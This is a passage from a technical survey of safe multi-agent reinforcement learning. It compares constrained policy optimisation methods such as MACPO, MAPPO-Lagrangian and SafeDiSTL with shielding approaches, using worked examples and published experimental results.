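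5. It tries this step at full length and then at shorter lengths, until the samples indicate a higher reward and a cost within the limit (backtracking).
6. If it finds no acceptable step, it takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.
7. It reweights the samples to reflect the agent's new policy and goes on to the next agent.

The second constraint in step 4 defines the trust region, the neighbourhood in which the algorithm relies on its approximations. The problem is convex, so the duality gap from the previous section does not arise in this step.

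An example with two parameters shows how the step depends on the current cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so that a step is at most 0.1 long. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), which means only the first parameter affects the cost.

| Expected cost now | Step x | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 below the limit | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.50 | +0.06 |
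| 0.03 below the limit | (0.03, 0.095) | +0.47 | +0.03 |
| 0.05 above the limit | (−0.05, 0.087) | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.20 above the limit | (−0.10, 0) | −0.30 | −0.10 |

In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost back to the limit, so the algorithm takes the recovery step. The reward falls, and the team's cost stays above the limit for at least one more round.

### What the neural version gives up

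Even for individual constraints, the theorem does not carry over to MACPO, because the neural version changes nearly every condition of the proof.

| | Algorithm in the theorem | MACPO with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Exact for every state and action | Estimates from a limited number of runs |
| Divergence | Largest value over all states | Average over visited states |
| Allowed step | Calculated from the remaining budget | Fixed threshold |
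| Reward and cost | Full surrogates | Straight-line approximations |
| What an agent sees | The whole state | Its own observation |
| Starting policy | Within all limits | Any |

The fixed threshold makes the largest numerical difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight ν is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage is 1 and the team is 1 below its limit, the theorem allows a divergence of at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. An agent that takes an action half the time could then raise that action's probability only to 50.4%. In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0065, about 260 times as large, which allows a rise to about 55.7%. Steps as small as the theorem requires would make learning extremely slow, but with the larger steps the inequality no longer gives a useful bound on the cost.

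Averaging the divergence over states also weakens protection against rare accidents. Suppose one in a thousand visited states is a near miss, in which an agent brakes half the time. An update that reduces this to once in 100,000 times has a divergence of about 5 in that state, but the average over all visited states is only 0.005, which is below the threshold.

The estimates come from few episodes, since each batch in these experiments held only 16 (16,000 steps). A policy that incurs a cost of 20 in one episode out of 20 has an expected cost of 1, five times the limit of 0.2 that Gu and colleagues set for one of their robots. A batch of 16 episodes has a 0.44 probability of containing none of the costly ones, in which case the policy's estimated cost is zero.

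### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the sequential updates but replaces the optimisation problem in step 4 with a penalty on the cost. Each agent takes a few gradient steps on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, and clipping discourages large changes in its action probabilities. The method is easier to program and doesn't need the matrix H, whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

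In the previous section, the Lagrange multiplier carried over from round to round. Here, the pseudocode resets each agent's multiplier to zero whenever its turn comes, and the agent adjusts it over a fixed number of steps, five in the experiments. The multiplier therefore does not reflect violations in earlier rounds. With the listed learning rate of 0.001, it would also stay very small unless the estimated violation were large. The settings also list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which may be the starting value the experiments used.

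Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints "hard" and those of MAPPO-Lagrangian "soft". Both algorithms limit expected cost, so neither enforces a hard constraint that applies to every step of every run. The difference is that MACPO rejects an update if the samples show a cost above the limit, while MAPPO-Lagrangian only penalises cost. They claim guarantees for both methods in their abstract, but the theorem does not cover clipped updates with a cost penalty. *SafeDiSTL* makes the same point in its notes on the two baselines.

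### The original experiments

To test the algorithms, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in a widely used physics simulator. Each agent controls part of a single robot. The running robot HalfCheetah, for example, can be divided between two agents that control three joints each or six agents that control one each. The agents share a reward and have to keep the robot away from walls or moving obstacles.

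In the Ant tasks, a walking robot moves through a corridor with folding walls. It incurs a cost of 1 at each step when its torso is less than 1.8 m from a wall or the robot has toppled over. HalfCheetah incurs the same cost when it is within 9 m of a moving bomb. Each episode has 1,000 steps. The cost limits for MACPO were 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant (a longer robot) and 5 for HalfCheetah.

These constraints are coupled, because the torso's position depends on all the joints. The benchmark therefore tests the algorithms on the kind of constraint for which the theorem fails.

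Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and published learning curves but no table of final scores. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian soon brought costs close to zero on all tasks, even from unsafe starting policies, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO kept violating the limits. HAPPO, which also updates its agents in turn but ignores cost, earned at least as much reward as either safe algorithm on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, though its cost was less stable early in training.

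In 2021 this was good evidence that agents could learn continuous control while reducing a safety cost. It was weaker evidence for safety during training. A team that starts with an unsafe policy has to violate its limit before it learns to stay within it, and curves of average cost do not show how often individual episodes exceeded the limit.

### Later tests and a method with warnings

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, retested both algorithms on a newer benchmark, alongside their own method. The table gives averages over tasks in which simulated robots try to move at a target speed. They trained each algorithm with three seeds and measured its cost at regular checkpoints.

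| Algorithm | Highest cost at any checkpoint | Final cost | Best return within the cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 855 | 525.34 | 866 |
| HAPPO | 792 | 536.05 | 1,023 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.94 | 738 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.54 | 1,593 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.30 | 1,709 |

MACPO has a theorem covering every update and MAPPO-Lagrangian has none, yet MACPO's cost peaked at about 40 times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian. The policies MACPO found within the budget also earned less reward. The comparison used three seeds and one set of tasks, so it can't settle which algorithm is better in general, but it does show that the theorem is a poor guide to how the neural versions behave.

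Co2PO assumes that many accidents in cooperative teams come from bad timing or missing information, since the agents have no conflicting goals. Each agent uses a network to predict from its own observation whether it will incur a significant cost within the next few steps. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a short message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's position, a learned description of what it intends to do, and a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether it will yield. The other agents read the most relevant messages before they choose their actions.

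For two drivers at a crossing, such messages could replace a traffic light, because one driver can announce that it will wait before either moves. Training also penalises agents for writing messages, so they learn to send few. The agents still need a working communication channel after training, which ordinary decentralised execution does not require.

Co2PO penalises expected cost, but Patel and Truong do not prove that it meets any cost limit. They deliberately tolerate violations early in training so that the agents explore more, and the cost peaks at 231. In exchange, the best return within the limit is about 7% higher than with MAPPO-Lagrangian. That return comes from the best compliant checkpoint, chosen after the fact, so the final policy may not match it.

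The results on a second group of tasks, in which agents navigate to several goals, are hard to interpret. Patel and Truong write that no method met the budget on any of these tasks, but their table lists returns within the budget for all five methods. HAPPO, which ignores cost, has the highest of these returns.

### Dividing a joint cost among the agents

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do little to help an agent tell whether it contributed to a shared violation. Suppose three robots are pushing a package past an obstacle towards a goal, and one robot should push sideways while the other two continue forwards. If the package touches the obstacle and all three receive the same cost, the two that did nothing wrong also learn to push less, and the package may stop moving.

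*SafeDiSTL* assigns each robot a cost based on its influence on the violation. The method first sets the episode cost to the largest violation in the episode. If the package comes too close to an obstacle by 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm at four successive steps, the episode cost is 6 cm. The algorithm records this cost as increases in the running maximum, here 2, 3, 0 and 1 cm, so the robots incur a cost only when the violation exceeds its previous maximum.

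To divide each increase, the algorithm differentiates the safety margin of the whole episode with respect to each robot's action at that step. The size of the derivative measures how strongly the action influenced the margin. The share of robot i at step t is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}, \qquad \tilde c_{i,t} = N\, w_{i,t}\, \Delta c_t$$

where z is the size of the derivative, N the number of robots and Δc the increase in cost. If the derivatives of the three robots have the ratio 6 : 3 : 1 and the cost rises by 3 cm, the robots are charged 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9 cm. The average is still 3 cm. The price on violations continues to depend on the undivided team cost, so the division changes what each robot learns without changing the limit.

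The formula uses only the size of the influence, not its direction. A robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can therefore be assigned as much cost as one that pushes towards it. *SafeDiSTL* lists this as a limitation and notes that the resulting updates are not unbiased estimates of the true gradient of the shared cost. It does not prove that the learned policy meets the limit.

Results on the package task show both progress and remaining shortcomings. Three agents had 500 steps to push a heavy square package past one, two or three round obstacles while keeping it at least 2 cm clear of them. Each algorithm trained for 15 million simulation steps with six seeds, and each trained team was tested on 500 episodes. "Safe success" in the table means the package reached the goal and kept its clearance throughout. All figures are percentages of episodes.

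| Obstacles | Algorithm | Reached the goal | Kept the clearance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | MAPPO | 38.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | MACPO | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 26.6 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | SafeDiSTL | 23.8 | 55.4 | 16.2 |
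| 3 | MAPPO | 17.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | MACPO | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

SafeDiSTL had the highest rate of safe success with any number of obstacles, but with three obstacles it failed in more than 96% of episodes and broke the clearance rule slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO never reached the goal and still broke the rule in over 90% of episodes. With one obstacle, MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, had more safe successes than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

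Part of the difference may come from the set-up. In SafeDiSTL and MAPPO all agents shared one network, while in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian each agent had its own. A fairer comparison is with versions of SafeDiSTL that divide the same cost equally among the agents. With one obstacle, these had at most 5.6% safe successes, compared with 35.6% for the full method, so dividing the cost by influence clearly helps. With three obstacles, the equal versions kept the clearance in 62% to 71% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for the full method, but they almost never reached the goal. Dividing the cost by influence got the package moving again, but with many more violations.

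The advantage of dividing by influence also varies between tasks. *SafeDiSTL* describes a traffic network in which six agents control how many vehicles enter a central area with a maximum occupancy. MACPO never overloaded the centre, but completed only 47.6% as many trips as MAPPO. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO and overloaded the centre for only 0.3% as long. One of the versions with equal division completed 78.6% as many trips, with an overload time of 0.5%. In a third task, four agents had to stay within communication range of one another on the way to a common goal. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 32.8%, although both kept the connection in roughly 55% of episodes.

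### Trained policies under disturbance

A policy that meets its limit in testing may exceed it when its sensors are less accurate. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in policies trained with four safe algorithms. In one task, six agents control the joints of a simulated robot hand that turns an object. Zhu and colleagues added small, bounded errors to the observations of one, two or three agents without changing the policies.

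Without errors, the average cost per episode was 0.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 66.1 for MACPO. When three agents received random errors, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero, but MACPO's nearly doubled to about 129. Errors chosen to do the most harm also raised MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost, to about 21. Testing with random errors can therefore miss weaknesses that an unlucky or deliberate pattern would expose.

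The reward often stayed normal or rose while the safety cost increased, so an operator who monitors only task performance might not notice the increase. Zhu and colleagues recommend also comparing the observed safety cost with the predicted one, and suggest training policies on disturbed observations.

They also derive an upper bound on the added cost. For a one-step disturbance, the bound is proportional to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as large for three affected agents as for one. In the robot-hand task, the measured cost of MAPPO-Lagrangian under the most harmful errors rose only from 8.3 to 21.4, so these experiments did not reach the worst case that the bound describes.

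### The case for learning without a model

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need only runs and a cost signal, not equations for the environment, and they handle continuous actions such as joint torques. For a robot hand whose fingers keep making and breaking contact, it may be infeasible to build a model accurate enough for a safety proof. In the speed tasks of Patel and Truong, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a final cost of 1.5, compared with 525 for MAPPO, and it found a much better policy within the budget. These algorithms may be sufficient when the cost stands for wear or energy use and the designer only needs to keep its average low.

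The argument is weaker for coupled constraints. SafeDiSTL's gains on the package task depend on derivatives of the robots' dynamics, which is information about a model. The derivatives can be estimated by repeating simulations with slightly different actions, but this takes many more simulations, and they may be hard to obtain when objects collide. There is also limited evidence that the methods would scale to a problem such as keeping a hundred separate vehicles apart, because the continuous-control results involve only a handful of agents, several of them parts of the same robot.

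Algorithms that learn without a model can still depend on a simulator, and all the experiments in this section took place in simulation. Learning the package task on real robots could damage them, and even SafeDiSTL's finished policies broke the clearance rule in 18% of episodes with a single obstacle.

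## How does a shield block unsafe joint actions?

The algorithms in the previous section learn from violations, so the agents have to cause some first. A shield can prevent violations from the first training step onward, but the designer has to supply a model of the environment. Before learning starts, a program uses the model to find the actions that could lead out of the invariant safe set. The shield then removes or replaces those actions while the agents learn and act. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for single agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended it to teams. If the model is correct, the shield enforces a hard constraint, whichever learning algorithm the agents use.

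### Computing a shield

The computation has five steps:

1. Write the specification as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves to an error state as soon as the observations and actions violate the specification.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment as a second automaton, which lists the observations that can follow each joint action.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round, the environment produces any observation that the model permits, and the shield picks a joint action. The shield loses if the play ever reaches an error state.
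4. Delete the error states. Then delete every state in which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeat this until there is nothing left to delete.
5. In each remaining state, allow only the joint actions after which every possible next state also remains.

The states left after step 4 form the invariant safe set. The model needs no rewards or probabilities, and it can omit anything irrelevant to safety. For the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use only the distance between the robots. We define the gap as orange's cell number minus blue's, so neighbouring robots have a gap of 1, and we assume that every move succeeds.

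| Gap | Joint actions (blue, orange) that cause a collision | Joint actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (right, stay), (stay, left), (right, left) | 6 of 9 |
| 2 | (right, left) | 8 of 9 |
| 3 to 5 | none | 9 of 9 |

Here the deletion ends after one round, because the robots can always choose (stay, stay). Suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, and they choose (stay, left). The shield replaces this with (stay, stay).

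Systems that cannot stop at once need several rounds of deletion. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must always hold less than 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, possibly with no outflow, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. A level of 98 litres is already too high if the valve must stay open for one more second, as is 96 litres with two seconds left and 94 with three. The shield therefore lets the valve open only at 93 litres or below.

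### The proof and the two kinds of minimal interference

The proof that a shield works is by induction. The system starts in a remaining state. Every allowed joint action leads to another remaining state under any environment behavior the model allows, and every remaining state has at least one allowed joint action. The system therefore never reaches an error state, and the agents always have an allowed joint action. The proof does not depend on how the agents choose their actions, so it applies to random exploration as well as finished policies.

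A shield that stopped both robots forever would also be safe, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues add two requirements, which they call minimal interference. The first is that the shield may change a joint action only if that action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this property for single agents. They show that for every action the shield blocks, allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model, whatever the agent did afterwards.

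The second requirement, which is specific to teams, is that the shield should change the actions of as few agents as possible when it corrects a joint action. Replacing (stay, left) with (stay, stay) changes only orange's action. But if neighbouring robots choose (right, left), stopping both changes two actions, while (right, right) changes only one. Blue then keeps its action and orange has to reverse. The shield could equally choose (left, left), because the requirement doesn't determine which robot should give way. A designer who wants the robots to take turns has to add that rule.

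### Masking actions or replacing them

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which programmers call masking. A post-posed shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a current masking tool that automatically generates a model from a simulated grid world. In one test, an adversary hunts the agent, and the tool computes the mask for the adversary's worst possible behavior.

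Masking is harder when agents choose independently, because giving each agent its own list of allowed actions also excludes some safe joint actions, as separate rules do in the corridor. The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoids this by collecting every agent's choice and then correcting any unsafe joint action. But it must be connected to every agent at every step, even after training, and decentralised execution normally requires no such connection.

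When a shield replaces an agent's action, the learning algorithm can treat the rejected choice in one of two ways. Suppose orange chooses left and the shield makes it stay. The algorithm can credit "left" with the reward that orange received for staying, but orange may then keep choosing left because the shield makes the choice harmless. Alternatively, the algorithm can penalize the rejected choice, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do, so that orange learns to avoid it without ever colliding. The penalty still doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training with either method.

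Punishing an agent for actions the shield rejects can also make its learned policy worse. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot in a grid world with a moving opponent. The robot submitted either one action or a ranking of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. The robot found the best route only when it submitted three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones.

For a single agent, shielding preserves convergence guarantees if the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for replacing actions stays the same, because the shield and the environment then form an ordinary Markov decision process. Multi-agent learning mostly lacks such guarantees even without a shield, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues study shielding's effect on convergence only through experiments.

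### Shields that guard regions

The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a map with 50 free cells, two agents have 2,500 combinations of positions and four have 6.25 million. If each agent has five actions, the number of joint actions also rises from 25 to 625.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and compute a factored shield for each. Each shield covers a region rather than particular agents, and handles whichever agents are there, up to a fixed maximum. For a block of nine cells and at most two agents, each agent is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block, so there are only 100 combinations of positions.

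In the corridor, one shield could guard cells 1 to 3 and the other cells 4 to 6. Suppose blue is in cell 3 and wants to stay, and orange wants to move there from cell 4. The handover works as follows:

1. The program turns orange's move into two requests, to leave the right-hand shield and to join the left-hand one.
2. Each shield checks its own region. The right-hand shield approves the departure, but the left-hand shield rejects the arrival because blue is in the way.
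3. Orange may cross only if both shields agree. Since they do not, it carries out a default safe action, which here is to stay.

The right-hand shield must allow for this outcome when it approves the departure. It must not let a third robot into cell 4 at the same step, because orange might still be there. Robots travelling close together therefore lose time at each border, even when all of them could safely move at once. The method also requires a default action that is always safe. Staying in place works for robots on a grid, but not for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air.

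### Collisions and reward with shields

In experiments by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, both kinds of shield prevented all collisions between agents. The table shows the average number of steps, followed by the average reward, for CQ-learning with and without shields on the four grid maps.

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.66 / 89.53 | 7.03 / 93.85 | 7.31 / 93.74 |
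| Pentagon | 10.96 / 88.96 | 12.08 / 88.44 | 13.20 / 84.88 |
| MIT | 42.93 / 30.38 | 28.38 / 73.94 | 29.96 / 37.96 |
| SUNY | 13.97 / 84.78 | 11.97 / 88.44 | 14.02 / 83.77 |

The central shield increased the reward on three maps and lowered it slightly on Pentagon. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. Agents with factored shields always earned less than agents with the central shield, and on two maps they earned less than agents with no shield. On MIT, they needed only 1.6 more steps than agents with the central shield but earned 36 fewer points. Waiting at borders can't explain most of this difference, so other penalties, such as the one for hitting walls, probably account for it.

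Computing a central shield for more than two agents failed on these maps. With factored shields, four agents could learn with MADDPG in the two larger layouts. They had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, while agents without shields had about 207 in the first layout and 14,419 in the second. The shielded agents earned less reward in the second layout, probably because agents lost points for every step spent away from the target, so pushing through and taking the small collision penalty could earn more than waiting.

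There were no collisions, as the proof predicts when the model is correct. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues worked in grid worlds with simple rules, and converted the larger layouts to grids by rounding positions to 0.1. The experiments show that the method can be implemented and how much it reduces reward, but they do not test whether a designer could write a correct model of a real warehouse.

### When safety cannot be certain

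A shield that enforces a hard constraint must account for every possible outcome. If a robot in the corridor can slip into the next cell, two neighbouring robots may collide even when both try to stay where they are. From any starting position, enough slips in a row end in a collision, so step 4 deletes every state. The designer then has to accept some probability of an accident and use the shield to keep it below a limit.

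A common approach is to block an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this rule doesn't enforce any limit on the risk over a whole run, because small risks add up. For example, a 1% chance of an accident at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one accident.

They also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the limit is 0.5, and an agent reaches one of two places with equal probability. In each place, it can take a harmless action or one that causes an accident. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one place causes an accident half the time, which meets the limit. A policy that takes it in both always causes an accident.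 The shield's only information is what the agent does in the place it has reached, so it can't distinguish these policies. It must either allow the policy that always causes an accident or block a safe one.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the difficulty by having the agent commit to a plan in advance. The state includes a budget q, the highest accident probability still permitted. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to every possible next state, subject to

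$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q, \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the accident probability from s′ if the agent acts as safely as it can. If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions. In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and could assign 1 to the first place and 0 to the second. It may then be reckless only in the first.

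The average budget never rises, and an accident state always has a budget of 1, so the probability of an accident can't exceed the initial budget. This holds during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is as good as the best policy that meets the limit. The limit is a chance constraint, so single runs can still end in an accident.

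Tests of the method used limits between 0.1% and 5%, in environments with up to about 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and received more reward than agents trained with a Lagrangian method or constrained policy optimisation. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially where the fastest route was also the most dangerous.

All these tests involved a single agent. A central controller that chooses joint actions counts as one agent, so the theorem would apply to it too, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents on the team. Agents that act independently would have to divide a shared budget among themselves, because none could see how much the others were using.

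### Probabilistic logic shields for teams

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own probabilistic shield. They build on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), which introduced the method for single agents. The designer writes rules in a logic programming language, and the program calculates the probability that each action is safe. The shield then makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them:

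$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\; \pi(a \mid s)$$

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy. Suppose orange moves inward half the time and stays half the time. Moving inward is safe with probability 0.2 and staying is always safe, so the average safety is 0.6. The shield lowers the probability of moving inward from 50% to about 17%, which raises the average safety to about 0.87, so orange is still unsafe about 13% of the time.

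Chatterji and Acar prove that the shielded policies are at least as safe as the original ones on average, but note that this does not guarantee safety at every step. They judge each agent's safety by its own rules, so for a coupled constraint the result is only meaningful if those rules assign realistic probabilities to the other agents' actions.

Their experiments mainly show that shields can steer a team towards a particular equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two players each earn 5 per round if both hunt the stag, while a player who hunts a hare earns 2 whatever the other does. A player who hunts the stag alone receives a penalty. Unshielded agents settled on hunting hares. When a shield forbade this, both agents hunted the stag every time and earned 5. A shield could also select one of the safe equilibria at the crossing, if the designer knows which one to require.

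In a grid version of the stag hunt, a strict shield raised the number of stags that two agents caught per episode from 0.09 to 77. Failed solo hunts also doubled, from 5.5 to 11.1, because agents that try to cooperate sometimes arrive alone. "Safe" in these experiments means following the designer's rules, which here increased the number of damaging mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence that such shields would prevent collisions.

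### One missing transition

The table for the corridor assumed that every move succeeds. Under that assumption, neighbouring robots that both move left keep a gap of 1, so the shield allows (left, left). But if blue is in cell 1, against the wall, and orange is in cell 2, blue can't move and orange collides with it. The induction fails because it covers only the next states in the model, and the model has no transition from a gap of 1 to a gap of 0 under (left, left).

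The designer can add the missing transition, but a model that tracks only the gap doesn't record whether a wall is near. The shield would then have to forbid neighbouring robots from moving left together or right together anywhere in the corridor, which reduces the allowed joint actions at a gap of 1 from six to four. With a model that tracks both positions, the shield would forbid these moves only at the ends of the corridor, but the model needs 15 collision-free states instead of five. Coarser models take less computation to solve, but they have to allow for more possibilities, so the shield blocks more actions.

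An error in the model can also disable the shield for the rest of a run. Alshiekh and colleagues only require the shield to work in environments that fit the model, so they count any departure from the model as a win for the shield. After such a departure, their shield allows every action.

Designers who don't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate an interval for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in those intervals. Every policy under the shield meets the limit on accidents if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, which the designer can ensure with, say, 95% confidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar guarantee from a fixed set of past data, so the agent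 doesn't have to collect data by exploring.

Data alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The corridor has 36 pairs of cells and nine joint actions, so there are up to 36² × 9 = 11,664 transition probabilities to estimate. Suppose a designer tries one joint action in one state 1,000 times and always sees the same result. If the confidence intervals for all these probabilities must hold together with 95% confidence, any other result could still have a probability of up to 1.3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common workaround: assume a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. With a minimum of 2%, the 1,000 trials would be enough to rule out any unseen transition for that state and joint action. The trials must also cover the right states, because trials in the middle of the corridor don't show what happens at the wall.

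In their experiments, shields built from intervals met the required safety level, while shields built from the most likely probabilities often failed to do so when data were limited. The tests used only three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes, so the evidence for the intervals comes mainly from the proof. The researchers drew up to 20,000 samples for every state-action pair, and with too few samples they could not construct a shield. They took the samples from a simulator, where dangerous actions do no harm, so the guarantee holds for a real system only if the simulator has the same transition probabilities. They leave environments with several independent decision-makers to future work.

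Other methods correct the model while the agent is learning. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers an automaton from what the agent observes, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes the shield as its probability estimates improve. In the second method's aircraft test, the adaptive shield led to slightly more reward but slightly riskier behaviour. Heck and colleagues warn that the timing of updates matters even when the model is correct. Their shield starts out strict and allows more actions after each episode, but loosening it mid-episode could let unsafe policies through.

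*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states its assumptions about the environment as logical formulas, detects when an observation contradicts one, and repairs the formulas during operation. The repair helps if the first contradiction is harmless, such as a robot slipping when no other robot is near. But in the corridor, the first contradiction would be the collision at the wall.

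## Can each agent carry its own shield?

The central shield in the previous section needs every agent's choice before anyone moves, so a single lost radio link can disable it. Agents that act without communicating need local shields, each of which restricts one agent's actions using only what that agent can observe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small game to show the difficulty. Two agents each play 0 or 1, the only unsafe combination is (1, 1), and the team earns most from (1, 0).

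If a shield must ensure safety whatever the teammate does, it has to forbid 1, because the teammate might also play 1. If both agents carry such shields, they can only play (0, 0). But if agent 2 commits to always playing 0 and its shield enforces this, agent 1 can safely play 1.

| Joint action | Safe? | Shields without promises | Agent 2 promises to play 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | allowed | allowed |
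| (1, 0) | yes | blocked | allowed |
| (0, 1) | yes | blocked | blocked |
| (1, 1) | no | blocked | blocked |

Local shields permit every combination of an action from one agent's list with an action from the other's, so the permitted joint actions always form a rectangle. The three safe joint actions don't form a rectangle, so local shields that rule out every unsafe joint action can permit at most two of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a rectangle, which differ mainly in how much of the whole system a program has to model.

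### Splitting a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one list of allowed actions per agent. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the procedure begins with a single safe joint action and adds individual actions one at a time, keeping each addition only if every joint action the lists then permit is safe.

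In the corridor, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 5, the program could begin with (stay, stay). It can then add "left" and "right" to blue's list and "right" to orange's. It can't also add "left" to orange's list, because the lists would then permit (right, left). The final lists allow six of the eight safe joint actions, like the separate rules in the first section. If the program extends orange's list first, orange gets all three actions and blue gets only two.

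The loss is greater when the robots are in neighbouring cells. Away from the walls, six joint actions are safe, but the largest rectangle contains only four, in which blue moves left or stays and orange stays or moves right. This excludes (left, left) and (right, right), so the robots can't both move in the same direction.

Both robots must also know the gap between them, because each gap has its own pair of lists. The procedure therefore rejects an addition to a list if an agent could not tell afterwards which state the shield is in.

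Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including a task in which the agents have momentum. Without a shield, agents collided thousands of times during training. Splitting the central shield among the agents removes the need for a radio link, but someone still has to compute the central shield first, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not do for more than two agents on their grid maps.

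### When agents see different things

Until 2024, multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) removes this requirement. It turns the choice of the agents' lists of permitted actions into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for settings of yes/no variables that satisfy a set of conditions. One can picture a variable for every agent, observation and action, set to "yes" if the agent may take that action after that observation. The conditions require every combination of permitted actions to be safe.

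An agent then has to use the same list in all states that look the same to it. Suppose blue is in cell 3, sees only the neighbouring cells and finds them empty. Orange could be in cell 5 or 6. Blue may move right only if this is safe in both cases, even though it is always safe when orange is in cell 6.

In a later paper, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers train a shield for teams that have neither a model nor a written safety specification. The proof in the previous section assumes a correct model, so it doesn't apply to this shield.

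Memory can make up for some of what an agent doesn't see. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) consider two robots that see nothing. Their observations never change, so a shield without memory would have to allow the same actions at every step, and no such shield is safe in the example grid. Instead, the designer writes a schedule of which positions are safe after each step, and each local shield counts the steps to determine which moves its robot may make. A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the robots never collide, whatever policies they follow within their shields.

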